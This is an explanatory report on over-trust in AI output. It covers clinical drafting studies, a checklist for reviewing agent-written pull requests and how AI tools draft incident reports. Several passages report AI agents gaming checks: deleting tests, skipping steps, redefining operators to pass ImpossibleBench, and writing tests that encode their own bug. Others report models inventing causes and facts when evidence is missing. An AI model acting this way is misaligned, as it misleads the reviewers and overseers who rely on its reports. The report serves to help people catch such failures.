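In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing a model's output, after seeing it, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. When the output was biased towards a wrong diagnosis, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning didn't undo the harm. The physicians also tended to rate these outputs poorly, so they seem to have sensed a problem without being able to correct it. The estimated effect is very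 large but very imprecise, so only its direction is useful.

People can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

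### Signing a machine's draft

Approving a pull request or an incident report is more like signing a drafted document than choosing a diagnosis, so the closest medical evidence comes from notes and messages that an AI writes and a clinician sends under their own name.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians answer patients' messages in a simulated inbox, using AI-written draft replies. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous reply unedited.

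Physicians did better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. One of the 50 AI drafts contained a fabrication, recording a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. One case is too few to estimate a rate. Six drafts also omitted something, but when the same six physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36. Without that comparison, readers might have blamed the AI for omissions that physicians also make on their own.

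Other studies found that checking a draft works fairly well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice what isn't there. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians made substantial changes, including to names and medication doses. But many edits only condensed or rearranged the text, so a heavily edited draft hasn't necessarily been fact-checked.

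A draft can also improve the finished document. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from AI-written reports scored 4.36 for report quality, against 4.12 for those who wrote their own. This is compatible with the results on wrong advice, because drafts that are mostly good can raise average quality while making people worse at catching the few bad ones, as the automated aid did for Skitka's students. A senior radiologist also reviewed every report before the hospital used it, and an engineering team may have no equivalent reviewer.

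### From clinicians to engineers

People did worse with wrong advice across quite different tasks, so the direction of these results probably carries over to engineering, but the percentages don't. Experimenters plant errors far more often than a good tool would make them, and Bainbridge's argument about monitoring implies that people will be worse at noticing errors when they are rare. On the other hand, participants in an experiment don't have to work with the code afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, all of which differ between a hospital and a software team.

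Engineers have a clear advantage over radiologists because they can run the code they review. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently, so reviewers should defer less when a change comes with good tests they trust. But this advantage only helps if reviewers use it. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues could run the programs and their tests, but they still missed about half the planted problems when they had no complete review to copy from.

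Incident reports are closer to the clinical notes, because the event is over and the evidence is scattered across records that take time to consult. In an AI-drafted report, a false claim that an engineer restarted a server would be much like the splint nobody applied. Someone who was there might catch it immediately, but a manager who wasn't would have little reason to doubt it.

Senior engineers may still be prone to automation bias. Very experienced radiologists did resist bad suggestions better than their juniors, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that those with more training were much less prone to automation bias. But in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, neither programming experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who judged the assertions correctly. Knowing the particular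 system may protect a reviewer more than general seniority does, though none of these studies tested that.

### Deciding before looking

Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues suggested helpful strategies for each of the most severe problems with AI review except overreliance. Psychologists have tested a strategy for overreliance called *cognitive forcing*, which means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept an easy answer. In the simplest version, people must record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

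In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. They tested three kinds of "cognitive forcing", designs meant to make people think before accepting the AI's suggestion. One asked for a decision before showing the suggestion, another made people wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so the method may be less effective for the reviewers who most need it.

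Evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians. Either the AI or the clinician gave a diagnosis first, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where the two agreed and disagreed. They reported 85% accuracy when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians with only conventional resources. Working with the AI helped, but committing first did not raise average accuracy. The average may hide a benefit, since committing first is meant to help in the minority of cases where the AI is wrong.

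When the clinician went first in the trial, the AI could see the clinician's answer and tended to copy it, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses fully matched the clinician's first three in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the AI did. A team that wants two independent opinions on a pull request should therefore keep the human and AI reviewers from seeing each other's comments until each has finished.

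For code, Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human has submitted theirs. They didn't test this order, so its effect on the number of bugs found is unknown. They accept that it won't save time, because the reviewer has to read the code unaided and then go through the AI's comments. Their timings give a rough idea of how much time it would add. Developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments when they had the complete review, and 12 minutes when they wrote their own from scratch. Five more minutes on a 42-minute review is tolerable, but a reviewer with a dozen changes waiting would spend an extra hour.

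An easier measure is to require a written reason for each decision. Gao and colleagues added a compulsory text box after some people in a pilot finished so fast that they seemed to have barely reviewed the code. In the main experiment, 30 of the 306 answers still gave no specific reason. People also filled in the box after seeing the AI's verdict, so even a good answer could be an after-the-fact justification for agreeing with it.

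## Reviewing a machine-written pull request

An agent that writes code usually also writes the description and tests, so a reviewer who reads those first starts from the agent's account of the change. The steps below start from the reviewer's own expectations instead. They are advice that has not been tested as a procedure, and the evidence for individual steps varies.

| Step | Sign that the reviewer skipped it |
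|---|---|
| 1. Read the task before the description | The reviewer can explain the purpose only in the description's words |
| 2. Say what the change should touch | Nobody asks about a file that the task gave no reason to change |
| 3. Compare the description with the code | Nobody can point to the lines behind a claim |
| 4. Read the risky parts first | All the comments concern names and formatting |
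| 5. Check whether the tests could fail | "Tests pass" is the only evidence anyone cites |
| 6. Ask the submitter to explain one decision | The submitter never had to answer in their own words |
| 7. Send back what is too large to read | The approval came sooner than anyone could have read the change |

### A refactor that can charge customers twice

In an invented example, an online shop charges customers' cards from three places in its code, each with nearly identical instructions for contacting the payment provider. A developer asks an agent to move these instructions into one shared module. The agent changes 620 lines in nine files, adds 14 tests and writes: "Refactor payment requests into a shared module. No change in behaviour. All tests pass." A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does.

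One of the 620 lines does change how the program behaves. The old code sent each charge once, with `send(charge)`. The new module uses `send(charge, retries=3)`, which tries again up to three times if the payment provider doesn't answer. But the provider may have taken the money just before the connection dropped, so a retry can charge the customer twice.

A reviewer who only skims this change could easily approve it, because the description is clear, the tests pass, and most of the diff (the display of old and new lines) shows code moving from one file to another. Even a reviewer who notices `retries=3` may take it for good practice, which is an example of surface plausibility. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the upper limit for review speed at 200 lines an hour. At that rate, reading the whole change would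 take about three hours.

Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation if the automated checks passed. For a refactor that claimed no change in behaviour, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's version and 19.7% an AI's. This was the largest gap among the eight, but one respondent in five would probably still accept the payment example.

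### Start from the task

Reviewers benefit from reading the ticket or bug report before the description, because an agent that misunderstood the task can write an accurate description of the wrong change. A reviewer who has read only the description can't tell that the change is wrong. Kamalı and colleagues cite research by Isik and colleagues in which 16.5% of pull requests failed to do everything requested in the linked issue.

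Reviewers should also check that the pull request links to the right issue, because software can now choose the link automatically. Kamalı and colleagues describe how one wrong link could cause errors at every later stage. In their hypothetical case, an agent links a small change in the user interface to an unrelated issue, and the author accepts the link without checking. Other agents then summarise and analyse the change against the wrong issue, and a tool that relies on their analysis recommends reviewers with the wrong expertise. Those reviewers receive several documents that agree with one another because they all contain the same mistake. The submitter can easily prevent this by opening the linked issue before requesting review.

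Before opening the diff, the reviewer should write down what the change should affect. For the payment example, two sentences are enough: "The change should affect the three places that charge cards, one new module and their tests. The provider should receive the same requests as before, in the same circumstances." The second sentence makes "no change in behaviour" checkable.

The list should also include existing code that the change ought to reuse. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests to crewAI, a public Python project. They used a model to score how similar in meaning each new function was to the project's existing functions, and gave each pull request the highest score among its new functions. These scores averaged 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for humans'.

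These are similarity scores, so they don't mean that agents duplicated 29% of their code. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances to score high. And one project may not be typical.

Huang and colleagues also used software to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on humans' work more often expressed disgust, anger, fear or surprise. GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, cites the paper as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code. That overstates the result, because the researchers measured the tone of comments, not approvals. They also didn't test whether reviewers were kinder about the redundant changes.

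GitHub advises reviewers to check, for each new helper function, whether the project already has one that does the same job. If it does, GitHub recommends requiring the author to remove the duplicate before approval.

### Compare the description with the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests in public projects. Their score combines three signals, each from 0 to 1: whether the length of the description suits the size of the change (*L*), whether the change includes the kinds of file that the description mentions (*F*), and whether the wording suits the type of task (*T*):

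score = 0.3*L* + 0.4*F* + 0.3*T*.

They counted anything below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 cases, or 1.7%. The true figure may well be higher, because in a sample of 600 they labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the clear mismatches, though about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The score also doesn't test the program's logic. The payment example could get zero for length and still score 0.7, since it changes the right kinds of file and its description reads like a refactor's.

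The researchers then sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by type of mismatch. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% had placeholder or generic text. Understated scope, which is also the problem in the payment example, was the most common type among refactors, at 40.5%.

Project maintainers merged 28.3% of the 406 seriously mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The low rate for mismatched pull requests is largely due to one agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of them and had only eight merged. Maintainers merged about 62% of those from the other four agents, so the overall rate may not mean that reviewers catch most bad descriptions.

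The length of a pull request's description mainly reflects the agent's template, so a long, well-organised description is not a sign of care. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the median description was 39 words for OpenAI's Codex and 393 for Copilot. Among fixes of the same kind by the same agent, accepted and rejected ones mostly had descriptions of similar length.

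The reviewer should compare the description with the code in both directions, first finding the lines that carry out each claim, then looking for lines that no claim covers. In the payment example, the new module and the 14 tests are easy to find. "No change in behaviour" is harder to check because it applies to all 620 lines, so the reviewer should treat it as unproven for now.

### Read the risky parts first

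A reviewer who reads files in the order the tool lists them may run out of time or patience before reaching the dangerous one. It is safer to start with code that moves money, checks permissions, deletes data or handles external input.

GitHub's guide recommends looking even earlier at any changes to the automated checks, because an agent can make a failing change pass by deleting tests or skipping steps. If a change weakens the checks, the guide recommends stopping until the author justifies it. The next step is to follow the most important piece of logic from input to output, which is allotted three minutes of a ten-minute review. Reviewing 620 lines in ten minutes means covering more than 3,700 lines an hour, so this schedule can only help a reviewer choose what to read.

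Changes meant to improve security also need an early look. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, on 675 such pull requests. It raised new warnings on 104 of them (15.4%), and maintainers still merged many flawed ones. These warnings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, though, and more than a third concerned inefficient text-matching patterns.

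The reviewer catches the payment error at this step. Charging a card is the riskiest thing the new module does, so the reviewer compares the old call with the new one and sees `retries=3`. That takes a few minutes, and the reviewer can read the other 619 lines later. Git can also colour moved lines differently from edited ones, which makes a single edit easier to spot in a large refactor.

### Check whether the tests could fail

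The 14 passing tests may not show that the retry is harmless, because the agent that wrote the retry also wrote the tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) argues that a model is likely to bring the same assumptions to both, so that a mistake in the code reappears in a test as the expected result.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes tests generated for a method that compares two pieces of text. A test generated from the correct version expected the answer "true", while one generated from a faulty version expected "false". The second test would pass on the faulty code and fail if someone fixed the bug. The paper also cites research in which models wrote far fewer bug-exposing tests after seeing the buggy code than after seeing the correct code, though they still wrote some.

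Descriptions have the same weakness. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a summary generated from code still depends on that code. If an agent misunderstood the task, its code, tests and description can agree with each other and still be wrong.

Some arithmetic shows what this costs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that test suites written by language models detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a written specification and inputs that triggered the faults. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, that tests catch 30% of those and that every sound change passes. The faulty share among changes that pass is then

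0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2%.

A second, independent check that also caught 30% would lower this to 5.2%. If the second check is a description that repeats the agent's misunderstanding, it catches nothing and the figure stays at 7.2%.

Agents can also cheat to pass tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on when generated tests count as independent evidence for releasing software, cites the benchmark ImpossibleBench. The benchmark's tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. The shortcuts ranged from deleting tests to redefining basic operators in the programming language.

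For a bug fix, GitHub recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code. A refactor should not change the code's behavior, so any new test that can run on the old code should pass there too.

In the payment example, 13 of the 14 tests replace the provider with a stand-in that answers immediately, so they would pass with or without retries. In the fourteenth, the stand-in ignores the first request and accepts the second, and the test checks for a receipt. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new, which proves that the behaviour changed. If the agent hadn't written it, running the tests wouldn't show whether the retries work, and the reviewer would have to notice that no test covers a provider that doesn't answer, and ask for one.

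### Ask a question or send it back

The reviewer should ask the submitter to explain one decision in their own words, preferably in conversation, so that the submitter can't paste in the agent's reply. The question should be about consequences, such as "What happens now if the provider doesn't respond?" A submitter who knows will mention the retry, even if the reviewer missed it. If the submitter doesn't know, nobody responsible for the change understands what it does to a failed payment, and the reviewer shouldn't approve it yet.

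In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 70.9% of the reviewers surveyed would ask a human author to clarify complicated logic, but only 50.0% would ask the person who had prompted an AI to write the code. Reviewers may expect that person to know less about the code, but they need to find out whether this is true before approving it.

A reviewer should send back a change that is too large to read as soon as they see its size. GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request when one touches more than five unrelated files or when the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. In the payment example, the reviewer could ask for one pull request that only moves code and another for everything else. The retry would then be in a change of a few lines, where it would be hard to miss.

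A pull request's size also predicts review effort better than its description does. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on 33,707 agent-written pull requests to predict which would attract the most reviews and comments. On projects outside the training data, a model that relied mostly on size and the files touched ranked a demanding pull request above an ordinary one 83% of the time. A model that used only the text did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. After a reviewer gave feedback, agents were also most likely to abandon large, multi-file changes that had no plan, wasting the reviewer's effort.

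In the same data, 28.3% of the pull requests merged in under a minute. These were fairly small, with a median of 68 changed lines, and some submitters may have read the code before opening them. But a minute is too short for anyone else to review them carefully.

### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues asked each respondent matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Reviewers say they already follow some of these steps.

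| What respondents said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the critical cases themselves is what most often convinces them to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often convince them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They would block a change if they couldn't verify one part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They would approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
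| Unclear ownership is a main reason to pause a review | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| A statement that the submitter can explain and maintain the change is among the most useful things to have | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change (65.0%) than those of a human-written one (52.1%), even though fewer considered tests enough to approve an AI-written change. This makes sense because a reviewer can learn a lot from an agent's tests without trusting them. For AI-written changes, respondents also gave lower priority to reading the description and higher priority to running the code.

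The companion paper on triage and accountability, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, covers how reviewers decide whether to start a review. Rahman and colleagues found that 66.5% wanted the automated checks to pass before they started on an AI-written change, and 56.9% wanted a clear description. The most common reasons for postponing or skipping a review were a vague, generic description (64.9%), a large change without a clear breakdown (51.0%) and missing tests for changed behaviour (51.0%). When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written code with little effort, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it before starting a review.

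The two papers appear to report the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The reported differences between human and AI code may also be too large. In the questions about accepting changes, the version about AI code always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so the researchers treat those differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

More importantly, both papers record what people say they do. An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues cite, instead recorded whether 385 developers accepted revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

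## How AI drafts an incident report and where errors enter

Suppose the reviewer of the payment refactor had missed `retries=3`, and the shop had released the change on a Thursday. At 10:00 UTC the following Monday, a network fault at the payment provider starts blocking its replies, and the retries charge some customers several times. An engineer in Berlin restarts the payment service at 10:15, but this doesn't help. The provider repairs its network at 11:20 and the errors stop.

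An AI tool then drafts the incident report: "A surge in traffic overwhelmed the payment service. The on-call engineer restarted it at 11:15, and payments recovered at 11:20. Follow-up: add capacity and improve monitoring." A manager who wasn't there would probably sign this. But there was no surge of customers, the restart fixed nothing, and the report omits the double charges.

An AI tool drafts an incident report by collecting records, cutting them to a manageable size, summarising them, filling in a template and supplying a cause. Errors can enter at every step, and each step uses only the output of the earlier ones.

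### From alerts to a finished draft

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built an early version of this pipeline. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes how the company combined fields from its incident-tracking product with discussions on Slack. Datadog gave the models no infrastructure data, so the drafts couldn't explain how parts of the system were connected or why they had failed. Compared with human-written reports, the drafts captured exact events well but were worse at describing the technical context and how to prevent a repeat.

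Current products collect more information. Drafts from incident.io use chat, the incident timeline, pull requests and findings from AI investigations, according to the vendor's announcement *Post-mortems just got a major upgrade* (2026). The documentation for Datadog's *Incident AI* covers meeting transcripts and an agent that pulls in logs, which are time-stamped records that programs write as they run.

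Evidence can still be missing, because a tool collects only from the systems and the period it covers. In the payment example, customers reported double charges to the support desk, but the tool can't access support tickets. It also checks only releases from the previous 24 hours, so it misses Thursday's change. The draft doesn't indicate that either record is missing.

The tool must then cut the records, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-4 initially accepted 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and Datadog's team later had a version that accepted 128,000. If each line of a log takes 30 tokens, 56,000 lines take about 1.7 million. An agent therefore searches the logs instead of reading all of them, and what it finds depends on the search terms. A search for errors would miss the duplicate charges, because the provider recorded them as successful payments.

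When the tool summarises what is left, it can put events in the wrong order. Le and colleagues found that their drafts sometimes relied on outdated chat messages. One such message said an incident affected all regions, but a later one limited it to customers in a single region. Time zones can cause similar errors. The timestamp converter in Datadog's current report editor treats a time without a stated zone as local to the person doing the conversion, according to the editor's documentation, *Incident Postmortems*. The editor displays the results first, so that person can catch a mistake. In the payment example, the engineer wrote "restarted at 11:15" in Berlin time, an hour ahead of UTC. If that time is read as UTC, the restart appears to come five minutes before the recovery and looks like the fix.

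A template creates a different problem because it gives the model sections to fill. Datadog's 2024 system drafted the sections in parallel, which cut the time for a report from over 12 minutes to under one, but sections such as "What Happened" and "Root Cause" tended to repeat each other. Datadog's *Get an AI-generated incident postmortem*, which documents a preview feature for programmers, lists six fields, including a system overview and lessons learned. If the records contain little about how the system fits together, the model may fill the overview with a dependency that doesn't exist. For instance, a draft could claim that the payment service shares a database with the product catalogue, which would look reasonable because many shops' systems are built that way.

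The last step is to name a cause, and here a model can mistake correlation for causation. Palcuie, who helps keep the Claude models running at Anthropic, describes a recurring case there in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026. Claude's servers cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. When the cache fails, they have to redo that work, and a graph shows requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, it answered that traffic had increased and the team needed more servers, even though he had corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instructions fixed this case, but he expects the same mistake in others. Anthropic makes Claude, so he has little reason to exaggerate its failures. In the payment example, the retries increase the number of requests in the same way, and the draft calls this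 a surge in traffic.

The stated cause can also be too generic to be useful. Datadog's sample output for its preview feature attributes an outage to a database failover (a switch to a backup database) without explaining why the switch happened or why it went badly. Its action items are to improve failover testing and add monitoring alerts. The sample illustrates the format and isn't evidence of the product's quality, but a real report with the same gaps would still have every field filled in.

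People can steer the tool towards a wrong cause too. Datadog's investigation agent accepts hunches from responders, and its documentation gives the example "I think this is related to the redis cache" (Redis keeps frequently used data in memory). A good hunch saves time, but after a bad one the chat may contain both the engineer's guess and an AI finding based on it, which a drafting tool could treat as two pieces of evidence.

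### What the measurements show

Some models are unreliable even at copying facts out of a finished report. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports from the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They labelled 460 by hand and asked six models to extract details such as the service affected and when the incident began and ended. Accuracy for these details was 75% to 95%, depending on the company. But on Google's reports, the models got the start time right only 26% to 65% of the time, depending on the model and whether the prompt included examples. A long report contains many timestamps, and the first isn't necessarily when the incident began. When choosing the cause of Microsoft's incidents from a fixed list of categories, the models were right 53% to 74% of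 the time.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But a drafting tool's task is harder, because it has to find the start time in raw records before anyone has written a report.

*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested that harder job. Companies rarely release their logs, so the researchers, who work at Dynatrace, another monitoring company, made artificial ones. They had a model turn each of 90 public incident reports into a detailed plan of the system and its failure, then used programs based on these plans to generate logs averaging 56,000 lines. An AI agent analysed each log and wrote an account of the system, the phases of the incident, the cause and the evidence. Two language models scored each account from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, with 0.75 meaning a good match.

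The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73, and each incident took it seven to ten minutes and cost about two dollars. The best model with publicly available weights scored 0.49. Top models came close to full marks for the overall diagnosis but scored only about 0.7 to 0.8 for the timeline and for supporting their claims with evidence. Where GPT-5.4's answers had the weakest support, the model had usually omitted or misread the critical evidence. A report can therefore have the right cause but a faulty timeline, and a reader who recognises the cause as correct may trust the rest too readily.

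Real incidents are likely to be harder. The artificial logs mainly cover the part of the system that failed and contain less unrelated activity than a real company's logs, and the reference answers rely only on information in the logs.

A second benchmark shows what models do when evidence is missing. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) gathered 950 public reports from five cloud systems, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the fix, had GPT-4.1 condense the description of the symptoms, and asked eight models to name the cause. They then checked 375 answers by hand, from three of the models on 125 incidents.

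| Answer about the cause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and precise | 7 | 1.9% |
| Correct but missing details | 90 | 24.0% |
| Correct but with a factual error | 2 | 0.5% |
| Wrong, with invented facts | 84 | 22.4% |
| Wrong through faulty reasoning | 73 | 19.5% |
| Wrong for other reasons | 103 | 27.5% |
| No cause offered | 16 | 4.3% |

Only 26.4% of the answers were correct. This isn't an estimate of how often AI-drafted reports are wrong, because a real tool can usually see chat in which engineers discuss the cause. The models declined to name a cause in just 16 of 375 cases (last row), although they had only a summary of the symptoms, from which even an expert often couldn't determine the cause. A draft may therefore name a cause even if the tool never received the crucial record.

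The two benchmarks suggest that models diagnose incidents well when the logs contain the answer and guess when they don't. The comparison is loose because the three hand-checked models were also weaker than GPT-5.4. Still, an approver has reason to ask what the tool had access to before asking how good the model is.

### Why a wrong cause can score well

Tran's team needed the manual check because the usual automatic scores compare wording. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If this sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n*, a common version of the score is

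2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

Suppose the true cause is "File uploads failed because a configuration change broke the load balancer" (11 words). A load balancer distributes requests among servers. Two invented answers show what the score rewards:

| Answer | Shared words in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "File uploads failed because a database error broke the storage service" (wrong) | 7 | 14/22 = 0.64 |
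| "A bad load balancer setting stopped customers attaching files" (right) | 3 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The wrong answer scores twice as high because it repeats the symptom in the same words. Tran and colleagues point out that descriptions of causes often follow the pattern "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary already contains A, so the model's answer can get much of the score even if B is wrong.

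The example is based on a real case from July 2022, when Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. A configuration change to a load balancer caused the problem. The model's explanation was a failure in file uploading, probably due to a problem with "the backend service, API, or database", and it still scored well.

Scores that compare meaning instead of exact words have a similar weakness. On BERTScore, one such measure, the eight models' top answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on every company's reports, although only about a quarter of the hand-checked causes were right. Le's team also found in 2024 that high similarity to a human-written report didn't guarantee accuracy, and couldn't be sure the human-written report was right either. A team choosing a drafting tool should ask what share of causes experts judged correct and ignore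 similarity scores.

### Hochstein's objection

Better models and data would remove many of these errors, but Lorin Hochstein's objection would remain because it concerns what people stop doing once they have a draft. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity blog, June 2026), he argues that writing exposes gaps in the writer's understanding. An engineer who starts to write that a surge in traffic caused the payment errors has to describe the surge, so they look up the number of customers and find that it never changed. If a model writes the sentence, nobody has to look up that number. Hochstein also doubts that people who use AI to save effort will put much effort into checking its output, so he expects invented links between systems to go unnoticed.

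He considers this more dangerous than AI-written code because nothing immediately tests whether a report is wrong. Code goes through tests even if nobody reads it closely, and engineers can see whether advice during an outage helps restore the service.

Elezea's post of the same title (2026) endorses the argument and extends it to other kinds of writing. Hochstein is right that code fails faster and more visibly than reports do, but he overstates the difference. In the payment example, the faulty code passed because the agent wrote a test that expected the retry. A repeat of the same failure can also show that a report was wrong, but this evidence arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. If the shop adds servers and customers pay twice again in March, the team may conclude that it added too few.

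He bases his claim about writing on experience rather than an experiment, but companies that sell drafting tools accept it. Le and colleagues say the thinking a responder does while writing a report is as important as the finished document. They clearly labelled their drafts as drafts and highlighted the AI-generated text. incident.io concedes in *The post-mortem problem* that much of a report's value comes from writing it, and that AI should get people "past the blank page, not past the thinking".

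Hochstein does not object to using AI to gather material for a report, and the dispute is mostly about who writes the explanation.

### The case for drafting

The strongest practical argument for AI drafts is that many reports would otherwise never get written. According to incident.io's *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?*, the preparation often doesn't happen because the outage is over, everyone is exhausted and other problems are waiting. Oleg Strutsovski's blog describes one engineer's experience in February 2026. Reports that used to take 90 to 120 minutes took him under 20 with Claude, including 10 to 15 spent reviewing and correcting the draft, and reports that people had been too tired to write now got written. The model also proposed eight to ten follow-up tasks where he would have listed four or five, because it lacked information about which ones the team would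 do.

This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't show whether anyone learned as much. Some of the time saved had previously been spent copying timestamps, which is no loss, but the rest may have been spent working out what happened.

AI can also make the timeline more complete. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google rebuilds the sequence of responders' actions from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. They say that doing this by hand is slow and often leaves gaps. Palcuie, who is critical of Claude's explanations, calls it superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude about a burst of server errors. Claude found about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images, then found that roughly 4,000 similar accounts had been created in the same period. This was fraud, and Palcuie says he would otherwise have treated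 the errors as an ordinary bug.

A draft's value depends on what the team would do without it. If nobody would have written up a minor incident, a draft with a sound timeline and 15 minutes of review is probably an improvement, as long as readers know how little checking it received. After a serious outage, the team would otherwise have spent hours working out what happened, and a polished draft may persuade people that this work is already done. Le and colleagues likewise found that their first version worked better for incidents of low and medium severity.

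### What no log contains

A complete set of records still leaves out most of what the responders were thinking. In the payment example, the log shows that someone restarted the service at 10:15 but not why, and the right repair depends on the reason. Perhaps a restart had cured similar errors in October, in which case the team's instructions need changing. Perhaps the provider's status page showed no problem, and the shop needs a better way to detect problems at the provider. Or perhaps the engineer knew about the retries but believed that the provider ignored duplicate charges, in which case the shop should attach a unique identifier to each charge so that the provider can ignore duplicates.

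A model given only the log can invent a reason that fits the outcome, such as "to relieve the load". The engineer might not object, since the reason makes the decision sound sensible.

Chat and meeting transcripts preserve some of this reasoning. Google's system extracts the hypotheses that responders considered, and Palcuie wants on-call engineers to think aloud in a shared channel. But people seldom type out what they take for granted, and they may not want to write down that they misread a graph. In Palcuie's example, a team never tested a backup database, and Claude can't explain why because the reason lies in years of history that nobody recorded.

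Hochstein says somebody has to talk to the people involved, which a drafting model doesn't do. In Surfing Complexity's *Constraints and production pressure at eMudhra*, he picks out details in a company's incident report about the constraints its engineers faced and how these shaped their decisions. An AI tool could in principle ask responders about such constraints, but they would have to answer candidly, and someone would have to follow up on vague replies.

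### When a wrong report becomes evidence

Old incident reports are useful during new incidents. Datadog's documentation suggests asking its assistant "What was the root cause of incident-123?", and Google's tools use patterns from similar past incidents to suggest causes to on-call engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that these suggestions shortened the time to bring an incident under control by 10%. A wrong report can do more damage as more people and tools rely on old reports.

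Suppose the shop approves the draft about the traffic surge. When the provider's network fails again, an AI tool finds the old report and recommends restarting the service and adding servers. The engineer does both, the provider repairs its network an hour later, and the second report attributes the recovery to the new servers. The archive now has two reports that appear to confirm each other, and a newcomer has no reason to suspect that both come from one misread graph. Palcuie says he has seen this kind of "loss of truth" when unchecked reports spread through a company.

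Even a fairly accurate archive can mislead. If 10% of its reports give the wrong cause and a tool retrieves five at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

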